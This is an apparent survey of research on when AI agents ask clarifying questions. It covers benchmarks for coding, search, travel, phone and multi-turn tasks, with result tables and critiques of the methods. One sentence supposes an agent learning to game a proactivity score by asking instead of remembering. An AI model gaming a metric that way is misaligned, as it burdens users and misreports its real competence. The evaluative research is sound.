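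Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. Part of this may be an artefact, because they sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. Some tasks probably had no successes by chance, and would have looked easier in any new set of runs. Across all six difficulty levels, the success rate averaged 50% with simulated customers and 45% with American participants, a much smaller gap.

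Real users also differ from one another. In the same study, the agent succeeded with 51% of Standard American English speakers and 39% of African American Vernacular English speakers. A simulated user that matches the average person could still be a poor match for many people.

The recovered shares in *LHAW* and *SWE-Clar* measure how much agents regained from users who had exact answers and replied reliably. They may be too high for users who give partial replies or don't know the answer, and too low for clients who volunteer more than SWE-Clar's simulated client did. The large gap between having information and having to ask for it is a safer finding, because it appeared with people as well as with both simulated operators in Ask2Decide. Zhou and colleagues point out that the customer-service results may not carry over to coding.

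### The burden of being asked

Many developers want agents to check with them, at least in principle. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. Developers who said they stepped in when agents misunderstood a task were more likely to want to be asked (66%) than the others (40%).

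The survey recorded what developers said they wanted, not how they reacted when an agent interrupted them, and its sample wasn't meant to be representative. Still, 43% didn't choose a pause for ambiguity, which suggests that one rule for when to ask won't suit everybody. An answer may be equally useful to two developers even though the interruption disrupts one much more than the other.

Supervising agents already takes a lot of attention. In the survey, 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. 64% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without checking it closely. Approving an action differs from answering a question about what to build, but both depend on the developer reading what the agent has written. If frequent questions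 lead to careless answers, each question becomes less useful as well as more annoying.

Over-asking means asking questions whose answers are already available or would not change the result. Suppose an agent could ask a developer ten questions that each take 3 minutes to answer, but only two of the answers would save any time, 12 minutes each. If the agent asks all ten, the developer spends 30 minutes to save 24 and would have been better off if the agent had guessed everything. If it asks only the two useful questions, the developer spends 6 minutes to save 24, a net saving of 18 minutes.

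Simulated users are poorly suited to measuring this burden because they have no other work for questions to interrupt. They also tend to give higher ratings than people do. When GPT-5.1 and human participants rated the same customer-service conversations, GPT-5.1 gave higher scores for how willing a customer would be to use the agent again. Developers who have had to answer many unnecessary questions may rate an agent lower than a simulated user would.

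## Search, web and personal-assistant agents

An agent can avoid unnecessary questions by searching first. This works when the missing detail is written down somewhere, but the agent can't learn from a web page which of two things a particular user meant.

Suppose a user asks about an award-winning game from the Chinese developer Pathea Games. *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock* have both won awards. An agent that assumes the user means Portia will search for Portia's awards and find some. This seems to confirm the assumption, but a search for Sandrock's awards would also have found some. The agent then looks up Portia's publisher and the publisher's other games. The final answer can be about the wrong game even if every page the agent read was accurate.

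Asking questions doesn't help if they are all based on the agent's first interpretation. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang et al., 2025) describes a run in which the user wanted to identify a team sport where players take turns hitting an object at over 100 mph while the other side tries to stop it in the air. The answer was hornussen, a Swiss sport. The agent asked four questions and ran three searches, all about hockey-like features such as pucks, sticks and ice, and answered "ice hockey" with 75% confidence. Hornussen also uses a puck, so even a "yes" to a question about pucks would not have distinguished the two sports.

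### Ambiguity in a chain of searches

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a benchmark by researchers at Tencent and Tsinghua University that places ambiguities like these inside long searches. The researchers started with questions that take several steps to answer. One begins with a Pathea game that won a bronze prize at the GWB Indie Game Awards. The agent has to identify the game, find its predecessor's publisher, identify an award-winning game from that publisher, and look up a date in that game's history. The researchers then replaced each named award with "won an award", so two of the four steps have more than one possible answer.

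The benchmark has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguities of four kinds:

- Several people or things fit the description (38%).
- The user has a fact wrong (27%). One question mentions a country known as the "Land of Hajimi", an invented nickname.
- The answer depends on a date or version (24%), as when a footballer came on as a substitute in two matches and the question doesn't specify which.
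- The standard is unclear (11%). "The top three beer festivals" could mean the top three in China or in the world.

A language model plays the user and has one clue for each ambiguity. If the agent asks about the ambiguity, the user gives the clue, such as "I remember it won the GWB Indie Game Awards Bronze Prize." If it asks about something else, the user replies that this isn't the point that needs clarifying. The user also tells the agent whether its answer to each step is right, and a wrong answer ends the run.

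Under this rule, DiscoBench measures how often agents go wrong, but not what happens afterwards. A real user might not discover the mistake until the final report, if at all. But an agent that continued might catch its own mistake. For example, the game is described as a sequel in the second step of the Pathea question, which should alert an agent that chose Portia, the first game in its series.

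The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. The reminder is a longer prompt that warns the agent about ambiguity and encourages it to ask clarifying questions. The last column gives the average number the agent asked per task, without and with the reminder.

| Model | Standard prompt | With reminder | Ambiguity removed | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1 | 50.2 | 71.4 | 0.84 / 1.40 |
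| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 | 53.1 | 81.0 | 0.81 / 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8 | 38.9 | – | 0.58 / 1.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.5 | 38.9 | 74.4 | 0.64 / 1.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.4 | 35.1 | – | 0.54 / 1.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.4 | 38.4 | – | 0.49 / 1.19 |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 24.2 | 28.4 | – | 0.60 / 1.04 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 Preview | 16.1 | 24.2 | 45.5 | 0.34 / 0.70 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 16.1 | 15.2 | 42.9 | 0.61 / 1.10 |
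| Qwen3.6 Max | 12.3 | 14.6 | – | 0.07 / 0.42 |

Removing the ambiguity raised accuracy by 27 to 40 percentage points in the five models tested this way. The reminder recovered much less, closing about 31% of the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. MiniMax M2.7 did slightly worse with the reminder. Claude Opus 4.7 also lost about a point, but that is only two questions out of 211.

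The average task has 2.2 ambiguities, so most agents asked far too few questions, although runs that ended early never reached the later ambiguities. Tao and colleagues call the standard prompt neutral, but it tells the agent to ask when its search results don't identify a single answer, so lack of permission doesn't explain the shortfall.

With the standard prompt, the models' questions were on target in 79–95% of the steps where they asked any. In the April results for HiL-Bench, only 26–69% of questions were relevant. When a search turns up two award-winning games, it is fairly obvious what to ask, but a coding agent may have to work out for itself that a warning needs a version number.

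The models detected factual errors more easily than most other ambiguities. An agent that searches for the "Land of Hajimi" can tell that something is wrong because no such country turns up. When it searches for the top three beer festivals, it gets a good list and has no obvious reason to look for another.

### Asking, guessing and searching again

Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at the 146 ambiguous steps that nine of the models all reached. The table gives the percentage of these steps that the agents got right.

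| What the agent did | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Answered after at most three searches | 56.5 | 50.0–66.7 |
| Answered after more than three searches | 51.9 | 42.9–56.5 |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4 | 83.7–98.6 |

Guesses were right about half the time, roughly as often as a random choice between two candidates would be. But an agent has to get every step right to complete a task. If a task has three ambiguous steps and nothing else goes wrong, an agent that guesses correctly 56.5% of the time at each step will complete the task about 18% of the time. An agent that asks and succeeds at 93.4% of steps will complete it about 81% of the time. Pass rates on HiL-Bench are low for the same reason.

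The evidence is weak for the researchers' conclusion that repeated searching often does worse than guessing straight away. The agents chose when to stop, and they probably searched longest on the hardest steps, which would lower the success rate even if the extra searches helped. For some models the difference was under three points, and MiniMax M2.7 did better with repeated searching. It is safer to conclude that extra searching didn't substitute for asking a question. The agents may also have asked at the steps where the ambiguity was easiest to see, so the 93.4% doesn't show how well asking would have worked at every step.

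Exploring helps coding agents more, because a project's files often contain the missing detail. On DiscoBench, the agent can learn which candidates exist with a little searching, but once it has found two that fit, only the user can choose between them.

InteractComp provides some evidence that having a search tool can lead agents to ask less. Each of its 210 questions describes an obscure answer, such as hornussen, using only features it shares with something better known, such as baseball. The user can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". GPT-5 answered 25.2% correctly when it could ask but not search, and 13.7% when it could do both. Seven of the eight models tested both ways scored lower with the search tool, and the eighth scored the same, though some of the differences were tiny. When given all the hidden details, the eight models scored 41–72%.

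The agents' prompt warned that their first understanding was probably incomplete. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 still asked an average of only 1.9 clarifying questions per question, although it had 20 rounds to search or ask. Deng and colleagues then required agents to ask a minimum number of clarifying questions, from two to ten, before answering.

| Model | Correct when free to choose (%) | Correct when forced to ask (%) |
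|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 | 20–40 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10 | 16–24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 10–18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 2–6 |

GPT-5 reached 40% when it had to ask at least eight questions, so some of its failures came from stopping too soon. GPT-4o mini, which had already been asking more questions than any other model, got worse. An agent that can't choose a useful question gains little from a rule that makes it ask more. Each percentage comes from 50 test questions, so a four-point difference is two answers.

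Individual models' failures fit this split between asking too little and asking about the wrong things. Deng and colleagues attributed 70.5% of GPT-5's failures to answering after little or no questioning. In 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, the model had asked and searched but still settled on the wrong candidate.

These models are all from 2024 and 2025, and the test is deliberately harsh. The researchers revised questions that models could answer without asking, and they told agents not to ask the user to confirm a specific answer, even though a question like "Do you mean baseball?" would have been natural. Even when the user could answer in full sentences, GPT-5 reached only 25.7%, far below the 67.9% it scored with the hidden details supplied. Two commercial products with their own search software also did poorly. Doubao's Deep Search scored 10.0% and OpenAI's Deep Research scored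 6.7%.

### Preferences that come out gradually

Unlike a question about a game, which has one right answer, a request for help planning a trip may depend on a dozen preferences that the user hasn't mentioned. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a simulated traveller gives the agent the basic facts of a trip, and the agent has to choose options such as flights and hotels. If the agent asks about something relevant, the traveller reveals a preference indirectly. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might say that they keep a packed schedule and like to minimise transit time. If the conversation goes several turns without progress, the traveller volunteers a preference.

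When the agent could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, Claude Sonnet 4 did best at asking, drawing out 26% of the traveller's preferences. The traveller volunteered another 8%. Only 11–34% of the models' messages to the traveller asked about an actual preference, a much lower share than on DiscoBench. An agent can't learn from search results that this traveller cares about transit time, so it has to think to ask about it unprompted.

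Each part of the trip had about 19 options, four of which met all the traveller's preferences, so picking at random would be right about 21% of the time. GPT-4o did best with 36%, while eight of the 11 models got 22% or less. The researchers deliberately corrupted some search results, so missing preferences weren't the only cause of the low scores. More turns didn't reliably help, because many agents used them to repeat themselves or go off topic.

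Scores rose sharply when agents could recommend several options and were scored on the best one. GPT-4o's score went from 0.33 to 0.71 out of 1, even though the share of preferences it drew out by asking fell from 24% to 13%. Qian and colleagues see this as guessing, which is right if the score is meant to measure how well an agent understands the user. But a traveller may find a shortlist of three hotels more useful than another question, though coding agents can rarely offer several options like this.

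### Needs from earlier sessions

An assistant that has worked with someone before may already have the missing detail. If a user settled on a file format in an earlier session, the agent should use it again without asking. *π-BENCH* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks for five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a trainee lawyer. Each user's 20 sessions with the agent share a set of files, and many later tasks depend on earlier ones.

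The tasks contain 524 needs that the first request leaves out. Across the nine models tested, agents met 44–63% of these needs unprompted and asked about only 8–12%. Users eventually had to supply the information for the other 26–47%.

The proactivity score is the share of needs that the agent either met unprompted or asked about. To see how much earlier sessions mattered, the researchers removed the sessions leading up to the last task in each group of linked tasks.

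| Model | Proactivity with earlier sessions (%) | Without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 64.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 64.8 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.9 | 52.1 |

Removing the earlier sessions lowered scores by an average of 9.5 points, so the agents had used what they learned in them. But they still handled more than half of the needs without those sessions, so much of the score came from other sources, such as files, sensible defaults and questions.

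The score also gives an agent full credit for asking about something the user has already explained. Real users would probably find this kind of over-asking especially annoying. The agents asked so rarely that it can't have inflated their scores much, but an agent trained to maximise the score could learn to ask instead of remembering.

Losing the earlier sessions lowered the quality of the finished work by only 2.5 points on average, because the user supplied whatever the agent had missed. A measure of the final result can therefore hide how much the user had to do, as it did with the rejected plans in Ask2Decide. The difference was greatest when agents prepared legal matters for a colleague to take over. In these tasks, agents met 84% of the requirements for the finished work but had dealt with only 38% of the unstated needs before the user raised them.

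### Agents that operate phones

A phone agent taps and types in apps, so it often encounters choices that the user never mentioned. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 240 tasks for 25 apps, with instructions at four levels of clarity. In one example, the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal from McDonald's with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. The most detailed instruction lists every step in the app, and the next gives only the full order. The third specifies a Filet-O-Fish meal but not the drink, and the vaguest specifies only "a hamburger meal". In 108 of the tasks, the agent needs to ask the user a question.

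Apps fill many gaps with default settings, which an agent can accept without noticing that it has made a choice. Sun and colleagues therefore made the hidden preferences always differ from the defaults. For example, if the app selects regular Coke, the user wants Coke Zero. As in HiL-Bench, this exposes agents that succeed by luck, but it makes asking look more necessary than it is, since many customers are happy with the default drink.

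*AmbiBench* counts four kinds of question as invalid:

- The user has already given the answer.
- The agent should decide the matter itself.
- The agent asks the user to choose without listing the options.
- The agent asks about a trivial step, such as whether to press the confirm button.

The third rule reflects an advantage phone agents have over the travel agents in UserBench. The menu is on the screen, so the agent can ask, "Coke, Coke Zero or Sprite?" The fourth rule makes sense for most buttons, but if pressing "confirm" spends the user's money, a question may well be worth the interruption.

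Other phone tests cover problems that *AmbiBench* handles less directly. *ElderBench* (2026) collected its instructions from older adults instead of removing details from complete instructions, so its wording includes hesitations, indirect requests and unclear references. In *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026), some instructions conflict with what the agent finds on the phone. One is to delete "all 3 notes" in a folder that contains four. The agent can't discover the problem until it opens the folder, and it should then ask which notes to delete, because the user may want to keep one they added recently.

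## Early assumptions in multi-turn conversation

In most of the tests so far, an agent that didn't ask for a missing detail never got it. In a chat, people often supply the detail a message or two later anyway. A wrong guess in the first reply should do little harm, because the model can drop it when the detail arrives.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues spread each instruction over several messages instead of giving it all at once. Models' scores fell by 39% on average, even though the user was ready to supply every detail before the end of the conversation.

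### One instruction in five messages

The researchers took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces, which they call shards. One instruction is a school mathematics problem about Jay, who is preparing for a snowball fight. Slightly shortened, its pieces are:

1. How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
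4. He wants 60.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. A model that answers after the fourth message will probably give 60/20 = 3 hours, and it has to revise that answer when it learns about the melting.

In a sharded conversation, a simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, reveals at most one piece per message. The first piece always gives the overall aim. After that, the user picks whichever piece best fits the conversation and rewords it slightly. If the model asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the user can send the fourth piece next. If the model asks nothing, the user sends another piece anyway, so a model that waits will still get everything it needs. The model's prompt contains no warning that more details are coming and no encouragement to ask.

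GPT-4o-mini also sorts the model's replies into seven kinds, including clarifying questions, general discussion and answer attempts (replies that offer a complete solution). Only answer attempts receive a score. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the user has no pieces left. In the 2026 conference version of the study, Laban and colleagues point out that each conversation gets the score of its best attempt. A model can therefore try Jay's problem five times in a sharded conversation but only once when it gets the whole problem at once, which makes the large losses more striking.

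Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, and that alone might lower scores. As a control, the researchers put all the pieces in a single message as a bulleted list. Models' scores with the list were 95.1% of their scores with the original instruction, although three of the smaller models reached only 86–92%. The scores are close partly because the researchers had already discarded instructions on which the list scored less than 80% as well as the original in a trial. But on the instructions they kept, the change in wording explains little of the loss.

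They also read 200 of the conversations and judged that mistakes by the simulated user or the scoring software affected about 2% of them.

### How far scores fell

The study covers 15 models, 600 instructions and six tasks. The researchers ran each instruction ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. The table averages the paper's scores across models. The first four tasks have right and wrong answers, while captions and summaries get a quality score from 0 to 100.

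| Task | Complete instruction | Sharded conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 72 | 51 |
| Writing a database query | 88 | 36 |
| Calling software tools | 90 | 51 |
| School mathematics | 87 | 60 |
| Captioning a table | 36 | 24 |
| Summarising documents | 22 | 14 |

Every model did worse on every task, except Command A, whose captions scored about the same. Strong models lost as large a share of their score as weak ones. GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B both lost about 38%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before replying, lost 36% and 39%.

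The paper's introduction reports a fall from 90% to 65%, which doesn't match these results. Across all six tasks, scores average about 66 with complete instructions and 39 in sharded conversations.

Few people would spread Jay's problem over five short messages, so the researchers tested whether the size of the pieces mattered. They split each of 31 instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less consistent with only two pieces, and adding more made little further difference. The experiment was small and used two older models, but it suggests that the main result doesn't depend on users revealing information unnaturally slowly.

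The kind of task mattered more, because conversations are risky when a later message can overturn the model's earlier work. When the user sent a German document two sentences at a time for translation into English, the same two models did about as well as when they got it all at once. A new pair of sentences rarely changes how the earlier ones should be translated, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

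In some ways the simulated user is easier to work with than a real one because it eventually reveals everything. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat, and only 34% of them did.

### Good runs and bad runs

An average can fall because a model can no longer do certain tasks, or because it does the same tasks less consistently. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues calculated two figures from the ten scores for each instruction:

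aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly the score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one, each averaged over all the instructions.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks ten times each and succeeds in 60 of the 100 runs. If it solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. A user can learn which tasks not to give a consistent model, but an inconsistent one may fail at a task it solved an hour ago.

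In sharded conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Scores for good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. Stronger models were more consistent when given complete instructions, but all the models were about equally inconsistent in sharded conversations.

On tasks with right and wrong answers, a model that succeeds in just two runs out of ten gets the maximum aptitude of 100 for that task. The small fall in aptitude therefore means that the models could usually still solve a task in some runs, not that they kept nearly all their ability. A user who has the conversation only once can't rely on getting one of those runs.

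### What models do in these conversations

Laban and colleagues searched the logs for habits that might explain the bad runs. The best known is attempting an answer too early. They grouped conversations by how far along the model made its first attempt and compared the average scores:

| First answer attempt | Average score |
|---|---|
| In the first fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| In the second fifth | 40.5 |
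| In the third fifth | 51.7 |
| In the fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| In the last fifth | 64.4 |

These figures cover only Python functions and mathematics. On the other four tasks, models nearly always attempted an answer in their first reply, which left too little variation to study. For captions and summaries, this was largely because the set-up called for an updated answer after every message.

The pattern appears within most models as well as across them, so weak models answering early can't fully explain it. But it doesn't prove that answering early caused the low scores. The timing was up to the models, which may have answered early mainly on problems that were harder or had a more misleading first message. The averages also combine two tasks, which may differ in difficulty and in how early models answer.

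The last row has a further problem. A correct answer ends the conversation, so if the researchers measured progress by the number of turns that actually took place, every conversation with a correct first attempt would land in the last fifth, however early the attempt came. It is unclear from the paper whether they did.

A better test is to stop models from answering early and see whether their final answers improve. Kamiński and colleagues did roughly this with probe-triggered questions, and final answers improved modestly in only two of the four models. Early answers may still do harm, but probably much less than the gap between 30.9 and 64.4 suggests.

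Models also tend to build on their earlier answers instead of replacing them. On most tasks, a model's first attempt in a sharded conversation was about as long as its answer to the complete instruction. Later attempts grew, and the final ones were 20–300% longer than that answer. Even the correct programs were 27% longer (850 characters on average, compared with 668), so some of them probably contained code left over from abandoned guesses.

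For example, in one conversation about the calories in a batch of pastries, Llama 3.1 8B began by describing four pastries that had nothing to do with the user's problem. It kept updating its made-up details as the user gave the real ones, then answered with the calories for the blueberry muffins alone instead of the total the user had asked for.

Models also neglected information from the middle of a conversation. In the summary task, the user sends a few new documents with each message, and the citations show which ones the model used. After two messages, models cited both batches about equally. After eight, 20% of citations went to the newest batch and only 8% each to the second and third batches. An even split would give each batch 12.5%. Models show a similar bias towards the beginning and end of a single long document, so the neglect may have more to do with long texts than with early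 assumptions.

Longer replies went with lower scores on five of the six tasks. For Python functions, the conversations with the shortest replies averaged 55.3 and those with the longest averaged 42.5. The exception was calling software tools, where the shortest replies scored worst. The researchers suggest that a long reply contains more assumptions, which the model may later mistake for things the user told it. This comparison is fairer than the one for early answers because it compares ten runs of the same instruction with the same model, so harder instructions can't explain the difference. However, a conversation that is already going badly could still produce longer replies.

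### Repeating the request and reducing randomness

If models lose track of what the user told them, repeating it might help. Laban and colleagues tested two ways to repeat it. In Recap, the user has a normal sharded conversation and then restates everything in one last message. In Snowball, each user message repeats all the earlier ones before adding something new. The table shows average scores on the four tasks whose answers can be marked right or wrong.

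| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded conversation | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |

For GPT-4o-mini, Recap recovered 44% of the loss and Snowball recovered 31%. For GPT-4o, Recap recovered 52% and Snowball 18%. Recap is harder to use in practice because software can't predict which user message will be the last, whereas Snowball can run from the start.

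GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it got all the pieces of a task in a single message, and 76.6 when it got them over several turns and then again together at the end. It had the same information in both cases, so most of the 14-point difference probably comes from what was already in the conversation. Researchers disagree about whether the model's own earlier answers caused the drop.

When a conversation goes wrong, starting a new one with all the requirements in the first message usually works better than continuing to correct the old one. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to list everything it has been told so far and pasting the list into a new chat. It helps to check the list first, since the model may have included its own assumptions among the user's requirements.

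The researchers also tried to make the models more consistent by lowering the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. When GPT-4o received complete instructions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations, its unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's didn't fall at all. Even with both the model and the simulated user at zero, unreliability stayed at around 30. Models aren't perfectly repeatable at that setting, and a single different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

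### Newer models and changing requests

The study won one of two Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR in April 2026, when the newest models it tested were already a year old. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, report that the award committee discussed this and decided that the conclusions still applied to current models. Later experiments mostly support those conclusions, although the drop in performance varies widely. For example, all five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) still did worse in sharded conversations, with relatively large drops on database queries and tool calls.

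Real users also change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested three kinds of change, which they illustrate with a restaurant search. The user may reveal a new detail (they are vegan), revise an old one (Brooklyn instead of New York) or switch to a related task (booking a table). The researchers built each conversation backwards from a benchmark task, so the user's final request always matched the original task and they could check the answer in the usual way.

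The main test has two changes of each kind, spread over up to seven messages. The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT-5.5 solved in that test and with only one kind of change at a time.

| What the user does | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the complete task at once | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Reveals details gradually | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Revises details | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
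| Switches tasks | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Does all three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

The row for gradual details is the closest match to the 2025 study, and on mathematics the problem has nearly gone away. GPT-5.5 lost 3 points, whereas GPT-4o had fallen from 93.8% to 67.9% on problems from the same collection. The newer test has fewer messages but is stricter in counting only the final answer. School mathematics is also about the easiest case for a strong model, because it can redo the whole calculation in its last reply.

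On search tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 19 points lower when the user gave details gradually. This drop is hard to interpret, because the model did better (57%) when the user also revised details and switched tasks, and the older GPT-5.1 lost only 4 points from gradual details on the same tasks. There were 100 search tasks and only 50 software tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Longer conversations also allowed more searches, because the search limit applied to each message separately.

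Switching tasks hurt performance most on mathematics and database queries. After each message, Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 98–99% of the time when the user had only revealed details, but 82% after two switches. The number of messages alone didn't seem to matter. GPT-5.1's score on mathematics stayed at about 87% when the researchers lengthened a conversation from four messages to seven by repeating earlier ones, but fell to 82% when they used the extra messages for more changes.

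Missing information therefore explains only part of these results. A clarifying question at the start would not have revealed that the user would later want something else. When the user had only forgotten to mention a few details, GPT-5.5 lost between 3 and 6 points on mathematics, database queries and software.

Neither reasoning nor restating the request solved the problem. GPT-5.1 did about equally well on math problems that changed during the conversation with its reasoning mode on (82%) and off (83%). Restating the user's current request in full at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75% on database queries with task switches, still below the 80% it scored when it got the task all at once. Training on such conversations looks more promising, at least in a small model.

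Three of the nine models, including GPT-5.1, scored zero on the software tasks in the main test. Tack and colleagues found that some agents had used up their limit of 100 actions per message, mostly on reading and searching files, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to follow the user. The software scores also aren't a fair comparison between models, because the researchers doubled the limit for two other models that often reached it.

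### When every message starts a search

Many assistants look up documents before they reply, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An incomplete message can lead the software to find the wrong documents, or the model to misread the right ones. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) separated these two effects in 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and seven retrieval methods, plus a version without retrieval.

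An early guess doesn't have to ruin a conversation if the model treats it as provisional. One experiment used 750 questions that each require several facts. One question asks when the *Real Housewives* series set in a certain state's largest city began, and identifies the state only as the one where the radio station WEKL transmits. The state is Georgia, so the city is Atlanta. In a sharded conversation, which reveals the question a piece at a time, the user first asked when "a certain series" began, and Llama 3.3 70B asked which one. When the user named *The Real Housewives*, the model gave the date for the New York series but also asked which city the user meant. Two messages later, once it knew the radio station, it gave the correct date for the Atlanta series.

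Models asked questions far more often here than the coding agents in earlier sections did. Clarifying questions made up 40.7% of replies, and answer attempts made up 44.2%. This is partly because an opening message such as "I'm trying to find out when a certain series started" gives a model almost nothing to guess from, while a request for pagination seems specific enough for an agent to start building.

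Handa and Azad scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct answer. When the software searched with all the user's messages so far, the average score fell from 43.6 to 38.5, a relative loss of 11.7%. When it searched with only the latest message, the loss was 16.3%. These losses are much smaller than the 39% in the 2025 study, but the tasks and scoring differ too much for the comparison to show how much models have improved.

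As in the earlier study, consistency declined more than ability. Unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. The table compares four of the models, using searches that included all the user's messages. Each cell gives the figure for complete questions first, then the figure for sharded conversations.

| Model | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
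|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57.4 → 52.0 | 63.0 → 60.1 | 11.4 → 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.4 → 44.0 | 56.2 → 54.3 | 13.5 → 20.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.3 → 43.6 | 48.1 → 51.2 | 7.6 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 39.0 → 29.5 | 44.0 → 37.5 | 9.9 → 15.5 |

Gemma 4 31B kept nearly all of its single-message performance, so a large loss isn't inevitable. It started 5 points behind Llama 3.3 70B and finished level with it. But its unreliability almost doubled, because its good runs got better and its bad runs got worse. This study also scores each conversation by its best attempt, so some of Gemma's good runs may be due to extra tries.

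Part of the loss came from rewording the question, before any conversation took place. With BM25, a method that matches keywords, listing all the pieces in one message lowered the average score by 11.7 points, and the share of necessary documents found fell from 45.6% to 18.6%. Three methods that first use a language model to pick out names or keywords lost only 1.4 to 2.8 points. Wording hardly mattered in the same control in the 2025 study, but those models weren't using the user's words to search.

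Handa and Azad compared pairs of runs in which the software found every necessary document both for the complete question and during the sharded conversation. The models still scored 11.6 points lower in the conversations. The difference ranged from 4.0 points for Gemma 4 31B to 19.0 for Qwen3 14B, and the four smallest models all lost at least 17. This comparison consists mostly of easier questions, because the software rarely found every document for the harder ones.

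Restating the whole question at the end worked much better here than in the 2025 study, but only with some retrieval methods. In tests on three of the models, with searches based on the latest message, restating recovered 92–123% of the loss for the methods that first pick out names or keywords, and 7–39% for the four that search more directly with the user's wording. BM25 found less useful evidence with the full restatement than with the last short message of the original conversation.

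## Why models do not recover from an early assumption

By the last message about Jay's snowball fight, the model has been told that the snowballs melt, yet it may still answer 3 hours instead of 5. Researchers have two main explanations for failures like this. One is that the model's earlier answer stays in the conversation and misleads it, so it adjusts the old calculation instead of starting again. The other is that the model misreads the user's lack of objection to "3 hours" as acceptance, so it treats the melting as a side remark.

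### Deleting the earlier answers

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* tests how a model's earlier answers affect its final reply by editing completed conversations. The researchers collected sharded conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on the six tasks from the 2025 study by Laban and colleagues. They kept every user message, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final reply again.

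Deleting the old answers raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 2,973 conversations. The gain of 0.027 is unlikely to be chance (the 95% confidence interval is 0.013 to 0.041). Spreading the instructions over several messages had lowered the models' scores by 0.137 to 0.224, or 0.186 on average, so deleting the answers recovered only about 15% of the loss.

The effect varied widely between tasks and models. Scores on tool calls rose by 0.223, but scores on Python code fell by 0.133. A plausible reason for this difference is that a half-finished program contains work the model can use, while an early tool call with a wrong setting is only a bad example to copy. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149, and the other four models improved.

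Deleting answers also shortens the conversation, which might help by itself. To check, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the long replacements raised scores by 0.068 and the short ones by 0.069, so length doesn't explain the gain.

They then replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it, a method they call Turn Surgery. They applied it to 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than it did with the complete instruction. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the final score. Among the 157 conversations with a right or wrong answer, 48.4% had a replacement that turned failure into success. Most replacements did not change the result, and about 11% made it worse. Replacing a late reply was about as likely to help as replacing an early one.

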